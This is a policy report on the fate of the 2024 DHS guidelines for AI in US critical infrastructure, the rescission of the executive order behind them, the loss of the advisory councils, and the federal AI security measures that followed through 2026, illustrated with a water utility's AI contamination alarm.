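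Many infrastructure companies are used to rules that they either meet or don't, while an AI system will only do something with a certain probability. A manager used to such rules may ask whether an AI contamination alarm works, but it is more useful to ask how often it fails and what happens when it does.

Small operators have the least capacity to do this work. Workshop participants said that workers with AI and cybersecurity skills were scarce and that small providers struggled to compete for them on salary. Older equipment may also produce too little usable data. A utility in that position could probably carry out Govern and compile a short inventory, but it would need help from its vendor, its sector or a larger neighbor to do Measure properly.

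Evidence that operators used the guidelines is hard to find. Crichton and colleagues name no operator that had applied them, and report that many were struggling to put AI risk management into practice. But their workshop took place less than two months after DHS published the guidelines, and companies did not have to disclose whether they followed them, so some may have done so without saying so. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concludes that AI adoption in US infrastructure is moving faster than the ability to guard against its risks. That could be because operators ignored the guidelines, or because they followed them and found them too general to help.

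## What happened after the executive order was rescinded

In mid-November 2024, less than two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, DHS published a second voluntary document, the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure". It kept the three risk categories of the April guidelines and gave more detail about who should do what. Trump had already said he would repeal the executive order behind both documents.

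### The framework of November 2024

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, DHS assigned voluntary responsibilities to five groups: providers of cloud services and computing power, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society (such as nonprofits, unions and universities), and the public sector. These responsibilities fall into five areas: securing the environments AI runs in, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and effects.

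For the water utility's contamination alarm, the company hosting the model would check its suppliers and encrypt sensitive data. The developer would look for ways the model could fail. The utility would control access to the system and tell its customers that it uses AI to monitor their water. A careful utility might have negotiated much the same arrangement by itself, but a small one could now show a reluctant vendor a government document recommending it.

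The AI Safety and Security Board, which DHS had appointed too late to shape the April guidelines, helped with this framework. In Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported the practices and that he expected members to implement them. This backing mattered because the members included the heads of companies whose models and chips operators would be using, though no member was required to implement the practices. Mayorkas predicted that the framework "will endure", but said only that he hoped the Board would persist.

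Morrison Foerster called the document the first AI framework specific to US critical infrastructure. The firm may not have counted the April guidelines as a framework, or its lawyers may not have known about them. If they didn't know, many small operators probably didn't either.

### What the rescission ended

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The lead agencies no longer had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year, and officials no longer had to work toward making the guidelines mandatory. The second round of assessments was due about a week after the rescission, so the hurried first round, which GAO audited, was the only one the order required agencies to finish.

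It is unclear whether any agency had begun work on a mandate. The deadline for taking steps toward one had passed about four weeks before the rescission, but Biden had not told agencies to announce what they did, so an agency could have started a draft and dropped it without anyone outside the government knowing. There is weak evidence that no mandate was close. About five weeks before the deadline, DHS was still publishing voluntary duties, and Federal News Network reported that Mayorkas was leaving it up to companies to adopt them. DHS suggested in the framework that governments could use law and regulation to advance AI standards, but only as a general possibility.

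The guidelines did not lapse when the executive order was revoked on January 20, 2025. Revocation lets agencies stop doing what an order required, but it does not withdraw documents they have already published. The guidelines had always been voluntary, and operators could still choose to follow them. If a water utility had copied parts of them into its contract with a vendor, the contract would still bind the vendor.

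Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told three White House advisers to work with the agencies to review everything done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Trump singled out two Office of Management and Budget memoranda for revision but did not mention the guidelines.

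The guidelines would be hard to call an obstacle to American dominance in AI, since they were voluntary advice on keeping power and water running and Trump named national security as one purpose of that dominance. The November framework was more vulnerable to that objection because in it DHS had advised public bodies not to fund discriminatory technologies, and Trump's order called for AI free of "engineered social agendas".

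Public records do not seem to show what DHS decided to do with the guidelines. DHS does not appear to have announced that it withdrew, archived or revised them, but an agency can let guidance go out of date without saying so. The updates DHS had planned do not seem to have appeared, so anyone who follows the guidelines today is probably relying on what the lead agencies knew in January 2024.

### The advisory bodies and GAO's recommendation

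On the day Trump rescinded the order, the acting secretary ended all memberships of DHS advisory committees, including the Board's, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. DHS abolished the Board on March 7, along with seven other bodies. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites a general order to shrink the federal bureaucracy and contains no criticism of the Board's work. The abolition removed the group that had helped write the November framework, which DHS had intended to be "a living document", as WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024) reported.

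The same notice ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which probably mattered more to operators. Since 2006, CIPAC had been the legal framework that let the industry councils meet officials in confidence. In a closed meeting, a company is much more likely to admit that its AI system failed or nearly failed.

After CIPAC ended, the oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group with the federal government, according to the think tank FDD (2026). Representatives of several industries said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials, Smart Cities Dive reports. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* says that owners and operators felt blindsided and that the new DHS secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wanted to repair the relationship.

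DHS announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on July 1, 2026, almost 16 months after it ended CIPAC. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI and appoints its members. It has councils for individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. DHS exempted it from the federal law that opens advisory meetings to the public. ExecutiveGov reports that it can run for two years initially and may be extended. It restores a place for private discussion, but Smart Cities Dive notes that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, so a company may still hesitate to describe an AI failure that could lead to a lawsuit.

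GAO's recommendation that DHS fix its instructions for AI risk assessments was still open in February 2026. CISA had planned to close the remaining gaps in November 2024, but DHS's new estimate was March 31, 2027. DHS told GAO that it had paused work on Biden's April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure while the administration reviewed its policy. It expected instructions from that review in June 2026 at the earliest, and agencies would then need more time to plan. There seems to have been no later update on the recommendation.

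The review comes from a March 2025 order in which Trump called on state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. Separately, DHS directed federal bodies to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states. If the government carries this out fully, the Congressional Research Service expects a variety of local arrangements to replace the national system. States know their own water systems and roads well, but they would struggle to spot a fault in an AI model that one vendor has sold to utilities in 30 states, because each state might see one or two failures and take them for local accidents.

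### Federal guidance and orders since 2025

The federal government has kept publishing advice on AI in infrastructure, but across several documents. The first was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Trump had ordered in Executive Order 14179. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the plan recommended a center where DHS and other agencies would help infrastructure sectors share information about AI-related cyber threats.

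CISA later issued guidance on AI in operational technology with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from six other countries. Robb (2026), in *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure*, summarizes its four principles: understand AI, consider whether there is a good case for using it in the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in safety and security. The guidance covers risks such as attackers manipulating a model's data and "drift", in which a model gradually stops matching the equipment it describes. A specialist from the security consultancy NCC Group told Robb that the guidance fills a gap because most AI guidance deals with office computing instead of operational technology.

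Robb also reports that staff at pipelines, power plants and utilities widely use ChatGPT, and that they would keep using it if their employers banned it, even if only to look something up on their phones. An operator could easily leave this out of the inventory of AI uses that DHS asked for in 2024.

NIST's planned profile for infrastructure is closer to the 2024 guidelines, because it would apply the AI RMF to every sector. One example system in Sheh and Stanley's concept note for the profile, dated April 7, 2026, is plant monitoring that resists manipulated inputs and checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which the model was verified. This is much like what the water utility would want from its alarm. The profile would also help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from a system. NIST has set up a mailing list and a group of interested organizations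 to comment on the work, but no draft seems to have appeared. NIST is also revising the AI RMF itself, so operators using the DHS guidelines are working from a method that may soon change.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, has more force, though mostly over federal agencies. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance on protecting civilian federal systems and on helping others, including "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", get security tools. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the fixes. *Trump Administration Launches AI Cybersecurity Collaboration to Protect Critical Infrastructure* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the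 administration launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle.

The order also deals with AI models that are especially good at hacking. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, partly to strengthen the security of infrastructure. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory license for new models.

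The table compares these measures with DHS's three categories.

| Measure | Scope | Force | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan's proposed center | Sharing information on AI-related cyber threats across sectors | Recommendation to agencies | Attacks using AI, and probably attacks on AI |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Attacks on AI; failures |
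| NIST's infrastructure profile | AI in office systems and operational technology, all sectors | Voluntary, at concept stage | Attacks on AI; failures |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal systems, software flaws and the models best at hacking | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Mainly attacks using AI |

None of the four covers all three categories in the 2024 guidelines. The president's order deals with attackers. It might help the water utility find a flaw in the software that runs its alarm, but it would not help the utility discover that only one alarm in 19 is real. The utility would need CISA's guidance for that if the alarm counts as operational technology, or NIST's profile when it is ready.

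NIST's separate draft profile on AI and cybersecurity has the same emphasis. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and stopping attacks that use AI. The first and third match DHS's categories, but NIST has defense where DHS has failures. That makes sense for a cybersecurity document, but an operator has to look elsewhere for advice on a system that fails on its own.

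CISA's role has also shrunk. It led the writing of the guidelines in 2024, but under the 2026 order the Treasury leads the clearinghouse and consults CISA. In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and said it would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organizations as well as AI companies. Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA had no visible role in the project. That was still true a month later, and experts told him for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the group could have trouble working with operators as a result. CISA's new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026). The plan does promise guidance on relying on outside suppliers, which would help operators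 who buy their AI from vendors.

### Arguments over the change of course

Trump says he made the change because "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle American AI companies. He argues in the 2026 order that cutting constraints has already brought growth and investment and sped up responsible adoption. This argument is mainly about AI developers, but a reasonable version applies to infrastructure. The first assessments did not establish how likely each risk was, so a mandate based on them could have forced a small utility to spend its only spare money on the wrong problem. Rules also take a long time to write and change. Agencies would have started from the January 2024 assessments, which might have been out of date by the time the rules were finished.

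Delay can also do harm. If the utility's laboratory takes three days to detect contamination, each month spent waiting for permission to install a faster alarm is another month of late warnings. This is true only if the alarm works reasonably well, but even an imperfect one could be better than none.

The argument from defense is stronger now than it was in 2024. AI now lets attackers build their tools much faster, as the attack near Monterrey showed. A utility with one person looking after its computers cannot find and fix flaws at that speed, and more guidance would not change this. A clearinghouse that finds a flaw once and distributes the fix to everyone might help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes the order's attention to small operators, but says many practical questions remain, including who will take part in the clearinghouse and how it will run.

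Rescinding the 2023 order removed very little burden from operators, because the guidelines were voluntary and no mandate was in force. It did prevent a future burden, but Trump could have done that by canceling the work toward a mandate while keeping the yearly assessments, which federal agencies had to do. The first year's assessments were poor, and GAO had just explained how to improve them. Without the assessments, the government has no regular process under the AI order for learning how operators in all 16 sectors use AI or what goes wrong. This information would also help an administration that wanted faster adoption, since it would show which uses were working.

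Ending CIPAC before its replacement was ready is also hard to defend by the administration's own standards. Trump's approach depends on companies cooperating voluntarily, and for almost 16 months those that cooperated had less legal protection.

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the government to go further than the 2024 guidelines and make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA leading on its cybersecurity. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group argued that an attack on AI companies or their data centers could spread to many other industries. Designation would give those companies a lead agency and access to federal help, but would not by itself require them to test their models for a water utility.

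The two sides disagree least about trust. Sheh and Stanley, writing for NIST under the Trump administration, say that adopting AI in infrastructure depends on the systems being trustworthy. A utility manager who can't tell whether an alarm works may refuse to buy it even if no rule forbids it, so good advice on testing could speed up adoption. Two years after DHS issued its guidelines, NIST had not yet published that advice for infrastructure.
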